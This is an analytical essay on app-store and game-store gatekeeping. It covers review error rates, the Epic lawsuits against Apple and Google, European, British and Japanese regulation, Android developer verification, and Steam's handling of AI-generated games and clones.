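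A store in that position can hire more reviewers, spend less time on each build or discourage submissions. Phillip Shoemaker, who used to run Apple's review team, expects Apple to start charging for submissions. Tsai (2026), in *The App Store Review Process Needs Fixing*, quotes his prediction that a first submission will stay free and each app will get a fixed number of free updates, probably four a year. Unlike the $99 fee, such a charge would rise with the number of builds.

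### The arithmetic of mistakes

A store that spends less time on each build will make more mistakes. Even if its error rates stay the same, more junk submissions will mean more bad apps get through, as in the earlier example of the store that wrongly admits one junk app in ten. That store never rejected a good app, but real stores do. For example, a check might stop 90% of bad apps, wrongly reject 5% of good ones, and receive 1,000 submissions.

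| | 10% of submissions are bad | 60% of submissions are bad |
|---|---|---|
| Bad apps submitted | 100 | 600 |
| Good apps submitted | 900 | 400 |
| Bad apps approved | 10 | 60 |
| Good apps approved | 855 | 380 |
| Bad share of approved apps | 1.2% | 13.6% |
| Good apps rejected | 45 | 20 |
| Mistaken share of rejections | 33% | 4% |

A customer who picks an approved app at random is nearly 12 times as likely to get a bad one in the second case. Yet a much larger share of the rejected apps deserved rejection, so a manager who judged the review team by how often developers won their appeals would think the team had improved.

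To bring the share of bad apps among those approved back to 1.2%, the check would have to stop 99.3% of bad apps. Checking the approved apps a second time, with the same error rates, would lower the share to 1.6% if the second reviewer did not miss the same things as the first. It would also add 440 reviews for every 1,000 submissions and raise the share of good apps rejected from 5% to nearly 10%.

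### What Apple's counts leave out

Apple publishes how many submissions it rejects but not how many mistakes it makes. The first three rows of this table come from evidence at the Epic trial, which iMore and 9to5Mac's *App Store review process has over 500 human experts* reported. The last row comes from Apple's own account of 2025.

| Year | Submissions | Rejections | Share rejected |
|---|---|---|---|
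| 2017 | 5.18 million | 1.69 million | 33% |
| 2018 | 4.79 million | 1.70 million | 35% |
| 2019 | 4.81 million | 1.75 million | 36% |
| 2025 | 9.1 million | Over 2 million | About 22% |

The share of submissions that Apple rejected fell by more than a third between 2019 and 2025. This may be because developers submitted better work, Apple became more lenient, or the mix of new apps and updates changed. The figures don't show which.

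Apple's totals of 9.1 million submissions and about 2 million rejections could also describe stores of very different quality. Suppose that 2 million submissions were bad, and that Apple caught 1.9 million of them and wrongly rejected 100,000 good ones. About 1.4% of what it approved would then be bad. Now suppose that 4 million were bad, and that Apple caught 1.5 million and wrongly rejected 500,000 good ones. It would still have rejected 2 million, but about 35% of what it approved would be bad. The totals also count submissions rather than apps, so a developer who is rejected three times and then fixes the problem adds three rejections and one approved app.

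Gonzalez Rogers made the same point about rejection rates in a footnote, and noted that the trial evidence did not focus on whether individual decisions were right. The closest figure to an error rate came from Shoemaker, who put it at around 15% in 2015, which the judge thought relatively small. At 2019's volume, that rate would mean about 720,000 wrong decisions a year. She did not separate false approvals from false rejections. Craig Federighi, Apple's head of software, acknowledged that Apple had tools for collecting data on malware on Macs but not on iPhones, so it had no such data on malware that got through app review.

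Outsiders can measure false approvals by testing apps that are already in the stores. Researchers at Cornell and Georgetown manually tested 155 face-swapping apps from Apple's and Google's stores, according to the news site Indicator. They found that 109 would make fake nude images of people without their consent, and another 16 blocked only some attempts. Face-swapping is an especially risky category, so the 70% failure rate is weak evidence about games or calculators. In a separate case, AppleInsider reported that some developers were surprised at what their apps could do. An app that relies on a general AI model can do more than its developer advertises or even knows about, and a reviewer who tries only the advertised function will miss the rest.

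App review probably keeps out many harmful apps, despite its errors. Gonzalez Rogers found that it reduced malware, mainly by catching apps that pose as something else, and also limited scams and pirated apps. Part of her evidence was a Nokia report that attributed Android's higher malware rate to disguised apps from third-party stores. Android also differed in other ways, such as weaker limits on what apps can do, so the comparison cannot isolate the effect of review. Epic Games (2021) had argued that review was cursory and yielded poor results, citing bad apps that Apple had approved, including games about school shootings. These examples did not show how many more bad apps there would have been without review.

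### Apps that change after approval

Many apps fetch part of their content from the developer's server whenever they open, as news apps must. The developer can replace that content at any time without submitting a new build, so customers may be using a different app from the one the reviewer saw. Epic exploited a similar weakness in August 2020, when it remotely switched on its own payment system in *Fortnite* using code it had included in an approved build without telling the reviewers.

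In 2025, Apple removed nearly 59,000 apps, including some it had approved as puzzles or calculators, because their developers had altered them after approval to commit financial fraud. It also rejected about 22,000 submissions that year for hidden or undocumented features. The two categories may not match exactly, but they suggest that Apple finds more of this deception after approval than before it. The 59,000 figure includes only the apps Apple caught and does not show how long each had been available.

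In November 2026 the non-profit research group AI Forensics exposed a network of apps that offered ordinary functions, such as pet portraits, but concealed tools for making sexual images of people without their consent. According to the Taiwanese news report *日常AI工具暗藏性深偽功能 研究揭廣告與商店審核漏洞* (林, 2026), the network had 444 linked app records, of which 27 were still in Google's store and 21 in Apple's on 11 September. Researchers traced the network to Chinese developers and a company in Hong Kong, according to *Nudify apps are hiding in plain sight on the Apple App Store* (Gangwar, 2026). Apple said that the apps had followed its rules when reviewed and that the developers had swapped the web content afterwards. It removed 19 apps after journalists passed on the details, while Google had already removed most of those in its store.

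Two weeks before the exposure, Apple had changed its guidelines to explicitly forbid developers from hiding an app's purpose during review and adding harmful functions later. The new wording makes it easier to justify removing such an app, but someone still has to find it. A store could look for these apps by retesting approved ones without warning, on phones that the developer cannot recognise as the store's. At 12 minutes per check, retesting 2 million apps once a year would take 400,000 hours, the full-time work of about 210 people. Checking only the apps that draw complaints or show unusual activity would take less time.

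Late removal also does little for people who already have the app. The Tech Transparency Project's *How Apple and Google Make It Easy for Kids* (2026) tested the stores with accounts for a fictional 13-year-old boy. Even after Apple and Google removed some of these image apps from their stores, the apps kept working on the test phones.

Tsai also quotes the writer Lex Friedman, who thinks that review as it stands mostly delays honest developers. A determined cheat can pass review and then change the app, while a reviewer who spends an hour on a bug fix to an old, respectable app has an hour less to look for fakes. Friedman proposes a programme for trusted developers. This would shorten the queue, since so many submissions are updates, but it would also make old accounts with clean records worth buying or stealing. Newcomers would face the strictest checks, much as new sellers did on eBay.

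### What barriers keep out

Bad apps that get through review cause scandals, but good apps that fail it usually disappear unnoticed. Original products are especially at risk of rejection because reviewers have nothing to compare them with. Shoemaker acknowledged that Google Voice, a calling service, and Rhapsody, a music service, were the first of their kind when Apple reviewed them, and that the company "just didn't know how to respond".

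A barrier also stops people who look at the rules or the cost and never submit anything, and a store's figures don't include them. The best-known attempt to estimate that loss concerns a law, the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which took effect in May 2018. It required app developers to get customers' permission before using their data, for example to target advertisements, and to let customers see, correct and erase it, according to *Impacts of the European Union’s Data Protection Regulations* from the NBER, an American economics research organisation. For a small developer, these requirements are a barrier to entry, much like a demanding review.

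Janßen, Kesler and colleagues (2022), in *GDPR and the Lost Generation of Innovative Apps*, followed 4.1 million apps in Google's store from 2016 to 2019. They attribute the exit of about a third of the available apps to GDPR, and found that the number of new apps fell by half in the quarters after it took effect. Using a model of how developers decide to enter the market and how people choose apps, they estimated that in the long run GDPR lowers app use by about a third, and also lowers consumer surplus, the value people get from apps beyond what they pay, by about a third.

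The loss is so large because nobody can predict which apps will succeed. If developers knew, a higher cost of entry would deter only those with poor ideas, and customers would hardly notice. If success were pure luck and one new app in 1,000 became a hit, halving the number of new apps would halve the number of hits. Real markets lie somewhere in between. Unpredictability was less of a problem for Nintendo, which dealt with experienced companies and a few hundred games, but an app store depends far more on newcomers whose work nobody has seen.

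The estimates are probably too high. The study had no comparison group of apps that the law left alone, so its figures would include the effects of any other change in Google's store around May 2018, such as Google's own clean-up of abandoned apps. The estimated fall in consumer surplus also depends on the model's assumptions and does not subtract the value of better privacy. An app that misuses personal data is harmful in a way customers cannot see, so some of the apps that left may have been worth losing.

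Apple enforces its own privacy rules through review and rejected over 443,000 submissions for privacy violations in 2025. It has also applied the EU's stricter standards worldwide. This hurts developers who cannot afford to meet them, but Gonzalez Rogers found that small developers also gain from review. People who trust the store will install apps from companies they have never heard of, which helps newcomers more than famous companies. Janßen and colleagues could not measure this benefit separately, because the EU law applied to a store that was already checking its apps.

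## Commissions, exclusion and the limits on app-store power, 2008 to 2026

When the App Store opened in 2008, Apple took 30% of the price of every paid app, and Google set the same rate for Android. Most apps are free to download, so this alone would have raised little. In 2009 Apple began to allow purchases inside apps, such as extra game levels, and took 30% of those too. To stop developers from avoiding the charge by collecting the money themselves, Apple required apps that sold digital goods to use its payment system. Developers could still have sent customers to a cheaper website, so in 2011 Apple banned links and buttons that led to one, a restriction known as an anti-steering rule. Reviewers could enforce all these terms by rejecting any app that broke them.

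The commission has little to do with the cost of reviewing apps. A taxi app goes through the same review as a game, but Apple takes no commission on its fares because it charges only for digital goods. Apple later cut the rate to 15% for subscriptions after their first year and, from 2021, for developers earning up to $1 million a year.

### Rivals inside the store

Apple also sells books, music and games, so it competes with some of the developers it charges, including Amazon with its Kindle app. Under the terms common among large publishers, the publisher kept $7 of a $10 e-book and the bookseller kept $3. Apple's commission on a Kindle sale would also have been $3, leaving Amazon nothing, while Apple's own bookshop kept its $3. Amazon removed the shop button from its iPhone app in 2011, and customers had to know to buy books on its website.

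In 2020 Microsoft wanted to offer an iPhone app that streamed dozens of games from its servers. Apple required each game to go through review as a separate app, although it let Netflix stream films without submitting each one. Apple argued that games are interactive and that parents rely on the store's age ratings and controls. The rule also protected the store's income from games and Apple's own games subscription, Apple Arcade. Apple dropped the requirement in January 2024.

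Apple had a stronger reason for restricting apps in a dispute over parental controls. It added its own Screen Time feature to the iPhone in 2018, and by April 2019 it had removed or restricted at least 11 of the 17 most downloaded screen-time and parental-control apps, by The New York Times' count. Apple replied that the apps used technology meant for companies managing employees' phones, and that this technology could expose a child's location and browsing. That risk was real, but it had existed for years while Apple approved the apps. In June 2019, Apple allowed the technology again, with limits on how apps could use the data.

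### The security defence

Apple argues that its terms are necessary for safety. It says that it can check every iPhone app because they all come through one store, that its commission pays for the checks, and that any other way to install apps would let fraudsters avoid them. In 2021, the US District Court for the Northern District of California accepted that security was a genuine reason for Apple's restrictions. The evidence for each step of Apple's argument is mixed.

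A company can check apps without owning the only store, as Apple does on the Mac. Developers can sell Mac software on their own websites. They pay Apple the same $99 a year as iPhone developers, sign the app in the same way, and upload it to Apple for an automated malware scan, which Apple calls notarisation. When a customer first opens the downloaded app, the Mac looks for proof of the signature and the scan, and blocks or warns about an app that lacks them. Apple can revoke its approval if the app later turns out to be malicious. Apple takes no commission on these sales.

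Notarisation is a weaker check than app review. In 2020 security researchers found that Apple had notarised Shlayer, common malware posing as a Flash Player update. The notarisation scan also cannot catch an app whose only fault is a misleading description. Apple's Craig Federighi testified that Apple found the level of malware on the Mac unacceptable and that it was far worse than on the iPhone. Judge Gonzalez Rogers gave this little weight, because Apple had no matching data for iPhones and had long advertised the Mac as safe.

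Since 2024, Apple has included human checks in its notarisation of iPhone apps that people in the European Union install from other stores. Its staff check that each app works, matches its description and is not an obvious fraud, but they do not apply the App Store's rules on content and business.

The cost of checking apps looks small beside the commission. If 12 minutes of a reviewer's time costs $10, reviewing the 9.1 million submissions of 2025 would cost about $91 million, in a business that collects billions. Gonzalez Rogers found that the App Store's operating margin was above 75%, so its costs, including payment processing, fraud prevention and hosting, came to less than 75 cents of the $3 that Apple took on a $10 sale. Apple objected that the estimate left out much of what it spends on developing the iPhone, which developers also use. That is a fair point about who should pay for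 the iPhone, but that spending is separate from the cost of checking apps.

A low commission does not prove that a store can cover its costs. Epic charged developers 12% in its own computer game store, but at the time of the trial it did not expect the store to make a profit for at least two more years. F-Droid, a store for free open-source Android apps, takes no commission. According to TechSpot, its staff review every package for features that work against users' interests and sign each app with F-Droid's own key. However, it offers only a few thousand apps, and programmers who publish their source code are less likely than most to be hiding something.

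The claim that a second way to install apps would admit fraud has the most support. Android has always allowed sideloading, or installing software from outside the device maker's store. In the post *A new layer of security for certified Android devices*, Frey (2025), a Google vice-president, reported over 50 times more malware from apps sideloaded from the internet than from apps on Google Play. Google later raised the figure to 90 times, according to a summary on daily.dev. Reputable companies can also introduce risks. When Epic released *Fortnite* for Android through its own installer in 2018, Google's engineers found a flaw that let another app on the phone swap in a malicious program. Epic quickly fixed the flaw.

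However, Google's ratio compares a store that checks its apps with the whole of the internet. Someone choosing between Google Play and a second store with its own reviewers would see a much smaller difference. The ratio also does not show how common malware was in either place. Google says its scanner, Play Protect, which examines apps from any source, identified more than 27 million new malicious apps from outside Google Play in 2025. So Android has a serious fraud problem outside the store, and Google can already find much of it without controlling where people get their apps. The evidence supports checking apps wherever they come from, but gives much less support to a single store, and almost none to a ban on telling customers about lower prices.

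### Epic v. Apple

Epic sued Apple and Google in August 2020, after they removed *Fortnite* for offering a cheaper way to pay. Epic lost most of its case against Apple. Judge Gonzalez Rogers defined the market as payments in mobile games, where Apple competed with Google, and held that Epic had not proved that Apple had a monopoly. But she found that Apple's anti-steering rule broke California's unfair competition law, because it kept customers from learning about lower prices. Her order, which did not mention commissions, required Apple to let developers in the United States add buttons and links to other ways of paying.

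The injunction took effect in January 2024, after the Supreme Court declined to hear either side's appeal. Apple then allowed links but charged 27% on anything a customer bought within seven days of tapping one, or 12% for small developers, as Indie Tooling's *Apple's link-out fee is at the Supreme Court. Run your numbers* (2026) recounts. The developer also had to pay a card company. The table shows how much of a $10 sale the developer keeps if the card company charges 2.9% plus 30 cents, a common US rate.

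| How the customer pays | Ordinary developer keeps | Small developer keeps |
|---|---|---|
| Apple's payment system (30% or 15%) | $7.00 | $8.50 |
| Link, Apple's terms from January 2024 (27% or 12%) | $6.71 | $8.21 |
| Link, no commission, since April 2025 | $9.41 | $9.41 |
| Link, rates Apple proposed in August 2026 (15% or 5%) | $7.91 | $8.91 |

Under Apple's 2024 terms, developers who used links earned less than those who did not, even before offering customers any discount. By a hearing that May, only 34 of about 136,000 developers had applied to use them.

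In April 2025 Gonzalez Rogers held Apple in contempt of court. Techdirt quotes her summary that the 30% commission had earned Apple "supracompetitive operating margins" and that Apple had responded to her order with a 27% charge where it had previously charged nothing. She also objected to the full-page warnings, or "scare screens", that Apple showed customers who tapped a link. According to 9to5Mac, she found that Phil Schiller, a senior executive, had urged Apple to comply, that the chief executive, Tim Cook, had sided with the finance team instead, and that a finance vice-president had lied under oath. She banned any commission on linked purchases and referred the case to prosecutors for a possible criminal investigation, as Bloomberg Government's *Apple Dealt Stinging Court Defeat on App Store Sales Commissions* (2025) reported. Within a week, Amazon had added a button to its Kindle app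 that led to its shop.

That December, in *Epic Games, Inc. v. Apple Inc* (2025), the appeals court upheld the contempt finding and part of the sanctions. Judge Milan Smith wrote for the panel that a permanent ban on any charge went too far. Apple may recover costs "genuinely and reasonably necessary" to support links, once Gonzalez Rogers has approved a rate. In August 2026 Apple proposed 15% for most apps, 10% for subscription renewals and members of its partner programmes, and 5% for small developers. Epic argues that Apple's own figures support 0%. The two sides still disagree about which documents Apple must hand over, so Apple can charge nothing for now.

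Apple asked the Supreme Court to review the case in May 2026. In its petition, Apple (2026) argued that a court may find civil contempt only when an order "clearly and unambiguously proscribes the precise conduct at issue". It also objected that the order covered every developer when only Epic had sued. On 30 June the justices agreed to hear only the first point, so the duty to allow links should survive whatever they decide.

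Apple's argument has some merit, because a company should be able to tell from an order what it could be punished for, and this order did not mention fees. But Gonzalez Rogers had ordered Apple to allow links so that customers could find lower prices, and almost no developer could offer a lower price after paying Apple's 27% commission and card-processing fees. If courts could punish only conduct they had explicitly forbidden, they would have to foresee every way around an order when writing it.

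In November, 32 states, the District of Columbia, Spotify and Microsoft supported Epic (Levytam, 2026, *32 States and D.C. Back Epic in Apple's Supreme Court Appeal*). The Supreme Court will hear the case on 11 January 2027 and will probably rule by the middle of that year. If Apple wins, it might be able to bring back the 27% and 12% commission rates.

### Epic v. Google

Before it sued, Epic spent two years offering *Fortnite* through its own website and Samsung's store instead of Google Play. It joined Google Play in 2020 because it had concluded that it could not otherwise reach users, according to the court opinion that Google (2025) attached to its Supreme Court petition. Android showed warnings and required extra steps when people downloaded apps from a website. Google had also made deals with phone makers and large developers that discouraged them from supporting rival stores.

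A jury found in December 2023 that Google had an illegal monopoly. The judge's three-year order stopped Google from paying phone makers, network operators and developers to favour its store. It also required Google to carry rival stores inside Google Play and to let developers use other payment systems. The appeals court upheld the order in July 2025.

Google had argued that Apple's earlier win should stop Epic from defining the market differently, but the court disagreed. In Epic's case against Google, the jury accepted a market for distributing Android apps, which Google dominated. Google had also signed contracts with other companies that Epic could challenge, whereas Apple had never allowed rival stores on the iPhone and so had no need to pay anyone to keep them away. As a result, Google came under the stricter order even though it was the more open company.

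Epic and Google proposed a settlement in November 2025 that would lower fees and make approved rival stores easier to install. In March 2026 Google announced a standard fee of 20% on purchases in newly installed apps and 10% on subscriptions. In the United States, Britain and the European Economic Area, developers who use Google's payment system pay another 5%.

### Europe, Britain and Japan

The EU's Digital Markets Act replaced lawsuits over past conduct with a list of duties for companies that the European Commission designates as gatekeepers. Since March 2024 Apple has had to allow other app stores on iPhones in the EU and let developers tell customers about offers elsewhere. Gatekeepers may take security measures, but they must justify each one as strictly necessary and proportionate.

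Apple opened the iPhone to other stores but added a new charge. Developers who accepted its new terms owed €0.50 for each customer's first installation of an app in a year, after the first million, wherever the customer got the app. The developer of a free app with 2 million such installations would have owed €500,000, though Apple later exempted developers with no revenue. In April 2025 the Commission fined Apple €500 million because its terms still kept developers from freely steering customers to cheaper offers. Apple changed the terms in June, replacing one large commission with several smaller ones, and appealed against the fine in July.

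In Britain, a tribunal ruled in October 2025 that Apple had abused its dominant position by charging excessive commissions. It put the competitive rate at 17.5% for distributing apps and 10% for processing payments inside them. The tribunal had to estimate those rates from other stores' prices because no rival had ever distributed iPhone apps in Britain. Customers could receive up to about £1.5 billion, though Apple said it would appeal. The same month, the competition regulator gave Apple and Google "strategic market status", which lets the regulator set rules for them. In February 2026 both companies offered commitments to review and rank apps fairly, and not to use what they learn from developers' submissions to compete with those developers.

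Japan's law on smartphone software took full effect on 18 December 2025. Apple now allows other app stores there, subject to notarisation, and takes 5% of sales of digital goods in apps downloaded from them. It charges up to 15% on purchases made through a link from an App Store app. A law can require a platform owner to allow alternatives to its own store, but the owner still controls the device and can charge for those alternatives, so regulators then have to decide what price is fair.

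### Android developer verification

As courts and lawmakers pushed both companies to open up, Google announced in August 2025 that it would require identity checks even for developers who distribute Android apps outside its store. It cited the malware figures. Frey described a pattern in which Google takes down a harmful app and its anonymous maker quickly releases another. She compared verification to an airport's identity check, which is separate from bag screening. Google confirms who the developer is but does not review the app, and it takes no commission.

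A developer shows identity documents, pays a fee and registers each app's package name, its unique identifier on Android. To prove ownership, the developer uploads a copy of the app signed with the private key that will sign all later versions. A new service on the phone checks whether an app is registered before a normal installation.

Verification makes it harder to start again under a new identity, which sellers can do on eBay to escape bad ratings. The money from one emptied bank account could pay for many bought or stolen identities, so verification should do more against people who release large numbers of low-value junk apps than against organised bank fraud. Google has required verification on Google Play since 2023 and said the checks had helped there, but Frey gave no figures.

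In February 2026, about forty organisations, including F-Droid and the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, asked Google to withdraw the plan. Their letter was published by one of the signatories, the software company Nextcloud (2026). The signatories object that Google would gain power over channels it does not own, including a list of every Android developer and the ability to disable any app everywhere. A developer whom Google wrongly suspended would have no other way to reach most users. People in countries under sanctions might be unable to register, and activists might not dare to. The signatories also argue that nobody has shown Android's existing protections to be inadequate, a claim that is hard to reconcile with 27 million malicious apps in a year. The European Pirate Party (2026), which also opposes the plan, concedes that sideloaded malware does real harm.

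F-Droid signs the apps it distributes with its own key, and many come from volunteers who may not want to give Google their documents. F-Droid said it could not force them to register, and could not register the package names itself because that would give it exclusive rights to distribute other people's apps. It warned that the rule would end the project.

Google made several concessions. In *Android developer verification*, Forsythe (2026) announced free accounts for students and hobbyists, who can share apps with a small number of devices without showing identity documents. He also described an "advanced flow" for installing unregistered apps. The user switches on developer mode, confirms that nobody is coaching her, restarts the phone, waits a day and confirms her identity. She can then allow such apps for seven days or indefinitely. The restart cuts off a scammer who is on the phone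 or controlling the screen, and the wait gives the victim time to talk to someone.

The Keep Android Open campaign counts nine steps in the process and argues that they are meant to stop almost everyone from finishing. It also points out that the process runs through Google Play Services, which Google can change without updating Android. That criticism matters most in the long term, because the process is usable now but depends on Google's goodwill. The delay is well designed against telephone scams, but it would do little against a fake app that a user wants enough to wait for. Programmers can avoid the delay by installing apps from a computer.

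Google's verification rules for Android apps took effect on 30 September 2026 in Brazil, Indonesia, Singapore and Thailand, according to Keverenge (2026), in *Android's controversial new sideloading rules are officially here*. Google had planned to cover every app in those countries from that date, but it narrowed the first phase to seven participating stores, including its own, Samsung's and Xiaomi's. Google's *Frequently asked questions* confirms that it is not yet enforcing the requirement for apps from other stores. The first phase therefore leaves out the direct downloads that Google had blamed for most of the malware, and will provide little evidence of whether verification reduces it.

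Worldwide enforcement starts in January 2027 with the same seven stores and will extend to every install source over several months (Pogorelec, 2026, *Android developer verification will reach every install source*). Google has raised the limit on hobbyist accounts from 20 devices to 50 and published a guide for registering apps that open-source stores distribute. It says registered apps already account for over 99% of Android installations. Popular apps dominate that figure, so it is little help in estimating how many small developers have not registered. F-Droid is still operating, and in September it announced the biggest update to its app in ten years.

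## Steam's open door, 2012 to December 2026

A Windows computer runs software from anywhere, so a store for PC games has no equivalent of Nintendo's lockout chip. Most PC games nevertheless sell through Steam, a store that the American games company Valve opened in 2003. Valve keeps 30% of most sales. A developer Valve rejects can still sell elsewhere, but to far fewer people. Valve's staff chose which games Steam sold until 2012. Since then Valve has let in nearly everyone and relied on ranking to decide which games customers see.

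### From staff picks to a $100 fee

By 2012 developers were sending Valve more games than its staff could judge. That August Valve launched Steam Greenlight, where developers posted a description, screenshots and a video of their game, and Steam users voted on whether they would buy it. Valve approved games ranked near the top. Posting was free at first, and people filled the site with joke entries and games they had no right to sell. Within days Valve began charging each developer a one-time $100 fee, which it gave to charity.

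Greenlight voters had not played the games, so they judged them by the seller's own video. Some developers also promised free copies to people who voted for them. But in February 2017 Valve said that more than 100 Greenlight games had earned at least $1 million each, and that it would probably not have accepted many of them under the old system, in which its staff chose the games.

In June 2017 Valve replaced the vote with Steam Direct. A developer now filled in paperwork, paid $100 for each game and got the money back once the game had sold $1,000 worth of copies. Developers Valve consulted had suggested fees from $100 to $5,000, and Valve chose the lowest. A year later it announced that it would accept all games except those that were illegal or, in its judgment, "straight up trolling".

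Steam's $100 fee works like Nintendo's prepaid cartridges, at less than a thousandth of the price. Valve keeps the fee only when a game fails. Suppose a junk game costs nothing to write, and earns its maker $5,000 if it catches on and nothing if it fails. Releasing it is then profitable on average if its chance of catching on is better than about one in 50. When even a bad game took weeks to write, the fee was small compared with the labor. For someone who generates games with AI, it may be the largest expense. A $1,000 fee would raise the break-even chance to about one in six, but it would also deter many beginners, especially in poor countries.

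### The case for letting everyone in

The economist Joel Waldfogel has made the best-known argument for open entry, using music. He and Luis Aguiar, in *Quality Predictability and the Welfare Benefits from New Products* (2018), studied the years from 2000 to 2008, when cheap digital recording and distribution tripled the number of new releases. Nobody can tell in advance which songs people will like, so some songs that a record company would have turned down become hits. If companies could tell, they would already have been releasing the best songs, and the extra ones would have added little. Aguiar and Waldfogel estimated that listeners gained nearly 20 times as much from the extra songs as from online shops having room for obscure records, the benefit people usually credit to those shops.

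The same reasoning applies to games. Suppose that 1,000 new games include 20 hits, and that a gatekeeper has room for 100 games. If its staff chose at random, they would find about two hits. If they were twice as good as chance, they would find about four and turn away the other 16, while an open store would carry all 20.

Buyers still have to find the hits. A player who tries 25 games at random from the gatekeeper's 100 finds one hit on average, compared with 0.5 in the open store. The open store is therefore better for that player only if its ranking more than doubles the chance of finding a hit.

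Adding 4,000 junk games, none of them hits, cuts the hit rate in both stores to a fifth of what it was. A player in the open store now finds an average of 0.1 hits in 25 tries. The gatekeeper's staff, still only twice as good as chance, find an average of 0.8 hits among the 100 games they admit. However, a lot of junk is easy to recognise, and a quick first check that removed all 4,000 games would put both stores back where they started.

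Ranking also takes more of players' time as the number of games rises. If 100 people must try a game to show whether it is good, 1,000 games need 100,000 trials and 5,000 games need 500,000. Players do these trials in their own time, and they stop when they keep finding junk. Kotaku reported that this was happening in February 2026 during Steam Next Fest, a week of free demos of unreleased games. Reddit users were tired of low-quality demos and were sorting the list by popularity instead. That saves each player time, but it hides new games that nobody has tried yet.

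### How Steam ranks games

Since June 2015, Valve has let buyers get a refund within 14 days of purchase if they have played for less than two hours. Refunds weaken Akerlof's lemons problem, because buyers can learn a game's quality before their payment becomes final. Refunds protect buyers less on a $2 game, because many people will not bother to claim one, and they can hurt the maker of a good game that takes 90 minutes to finish.

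Next Fest also lets players judge games before paying. Developers use it mainly to collect wishlists, the lists of games that Steam users have marked as interesting. At a developers' event in South Korea on 27 October 2026, Marc Wilkinson of Valve's Steam business team said that players see demos almost at random for the festival's first two days and get personal recommendations after that (Lee, 2026, *Valve Responds to Developers Fearing AI Slop and Clones*). Random display gives the ranking some information about games that have no history, and developers cannot manipulate it. Wilkinson accepted that random display also shows people junk, and said that many articles about bad demos drew only on those two days.

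Each demo gets a smaller share of the random showings as the festival grows. It had 3,536 entries in February 2026 and 7,240 in October, so if players looked at as many demos as before, each entry got about half as many showings.

Recommendations can still pick out a hit from a list that long. *Probably Stolen* topped a chart of October's most-played demos and a week later sold 200,000 copies in one day, according to Output Lag's *Steam Next Fest February 2027 is cancelled* (2026). One success does not show how many good games the ranking missed.

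It is less clear what happens when a game goes on sale. Wilkinson said that wishlists do not affect a game's visibility on Steam, but that the number of people who buy and play it does. Chris Zukowski, who runs the website How to Market a Game, thinks wishlists do matter. Aftermath quotes his view that a game with very few wishlists misses the 25,000 showings that Steam gives other games in their first two days. He was therefore not worried about a flood of AI games, since someone who generates a game a day has no time to collect wishlists. Wilkinson is in a better position to know, but Valve has a reason to discourage developers from chasing wishlists. Even if Zukowski is right, a lack of wishlists only keeps junk out of customers' sight, and Valve's staff still have to review every game before Steam ranks it.

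### AI games, from refusal to disclosure

In June 2023 a developer reported on Reddit that Valve had refused his game with AI-generated art because it was unclear whether the AI's makers had sufficient rights to their training data. The refusal concerned copyright, not quality, and it set a condition that hardly any developer could meet, because AI companies seldom published what they trained on. Valve said at the time that it did not want to discourage the use of AI and was following existing copyright law.

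Valve replaced these refusals in January 2024 with a disclosure rule. Developers must state whether their game contains material made with AI, and promise that this material is legal and does not infringe anyone's rights. If the game generates material during play, they must also describe the safeguards that stop it from producing anything illegal. Steam shows much of this disclosure on the game's store page, so customers can decide for themselves, where previously developers had to provide proof to Valve before release.

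GamesRadar+'s *Valve doesn't want to talk about it* gives annual counts from SteamDB, a site that tracks Steam's public data. The last column is the number of games released minus the number with a disclosure, and the 2026 figures run to about the end of November.

| Year | Games released | With an AI disclosure | Share | Without one |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 | 18,409 | 2,215 | 12% | 16,194 |
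| 2025 | 21,170 | 4,677 | 22% | 16,493 |
| 2026 | 29,554 | 12,311 | 42% | 17,243 |

Games that disclose AI use account for about nine tenths of the increase in releases since 2024. Releases without a disclosure grew slowly, so AI games have mostly added to the others rather than replaced them. *Valve cancels February’s Steam Next Fest as game reviews take 12 days* (Popa, 2026) reports that monthly releases nearly doubled between October 2025, when there were about 2,000, and October 2026, when there were 3,765, and that close to half of the 2026 games disclosed AI use. The October share comes from a count by one Reddit user, but it fits the trend in SteamDB's figures.

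The disclosures are an imperfect measure of AI's part in the flood of new games. They depend on developers' honesty and, as Creative Bloq's *Has AI ruined Steam Next Fest?* explains, cover only what players will see, such as art and dialogue. A game with hand-drawn art and AI-written code may therefore need no disclosure, although AI-written code has probably done the most to let people without experience release games. A disclosure also does not mean that a game is bad. The big-budget *Crimson Desert*, *Arc Raiders* and *NBA 2K27* all carry one.

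This makes the disclosure a poor filter for junk. As of February 2026, Steam also had no tag or setting for hiding AI games, so players had to open a game's page to read its disclosure.

### Most games find almost no players

The research company Alinea Analytics looked at the 11,127 games, demos and add-ons released on Steam in one recent month. Only 1,925 of them, about 17%, ever had more than 10 people playing at once, GamesRadar+ reported.

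The total includes add-ons, which people play inside another game, so the share would probably be higher for games alone. Reaching ten players at once is also hard for a small game. If 100 people each play for three hours during a game's first week, they put in 300 hours over 168, so on average fewer than two are playing at any moment. Even if all 100 enjoyed it, the game would usually fail the test. Still, most of these products must have reached very few people, which suggests that Steam's ranking is keeping much of the junk away from customers.

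GamesRadar+ concluded that low-effort AI games take little attention or money from better-known games, which is likely true. But an unknown game by a careful beginner has no track record, just like a generated one, and has to compete with many more generated games for its first showings to players.

### "We don't want to be gatekeepers"

At the event in October, developers asked Tom Giardino, also of the Steam business team, what Valve would do about AI. According to Lee, Giardino said that Valve did not want to be a gatekeeper over developers' choice of tools, and that using AI was their decision. Valve was already a gatekeeper in that it reviewed every game before release, but Giardino objected specifically to judging games by how developers made them.

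His position is reasonable on quality, since a ban on AI would exclude *Arc Raiders* and leave every bad hand-made game on sale. It also avoids a rule that Valve could not enforce without a reliable way to detect AI. But the problem for the developers in the audience was copying.

Several small studios had received emails that autumn demanding $200 in Steam items and threatening to clone their games with AI and release the copies first. Output Lag's *Valve won't ban AI-made games* (2026) described three cases and found no studio that reported paying. Takashi Mochibe, who is making the strategy game *Dragon's Chronicles*, suspected random spam and said publicly that the price was rather cheap. Giardino, who had not heard of the threats before, called extortion a matter for investigators but asked developers to report cases to Valve.

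To counter cloning, he recommended building a community of players and continuing to add features, because a single clever mechanic is easy to copy. He compared this with Valve's approach to piracy, which has been to make the legitimate version the best one. He also pointed out that people copied promising games from Next Fest long before AI, which has only made copying faster.

His advice works better for games that are already on sale. Unlike a pirated copy, a clone made from a demo can appear before the original, when the developer has no community yet. The two-person Korean team YNOT heard on 17 October that someone was copying its cooking game *Spookitchen* with AI, and withdrew the demo three days later, in the middle of Next Fest. PC Gamer's *Valve admits Steam has an AI slop and cloning problem* also reports that developers are growing reluctant to show unfinished work.

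If good developers stop releasing demos, players lose one of the few ways to judge a game before buying it. Developers of junk games have no original idea to protect, so they have no reason to withdraw their demos.

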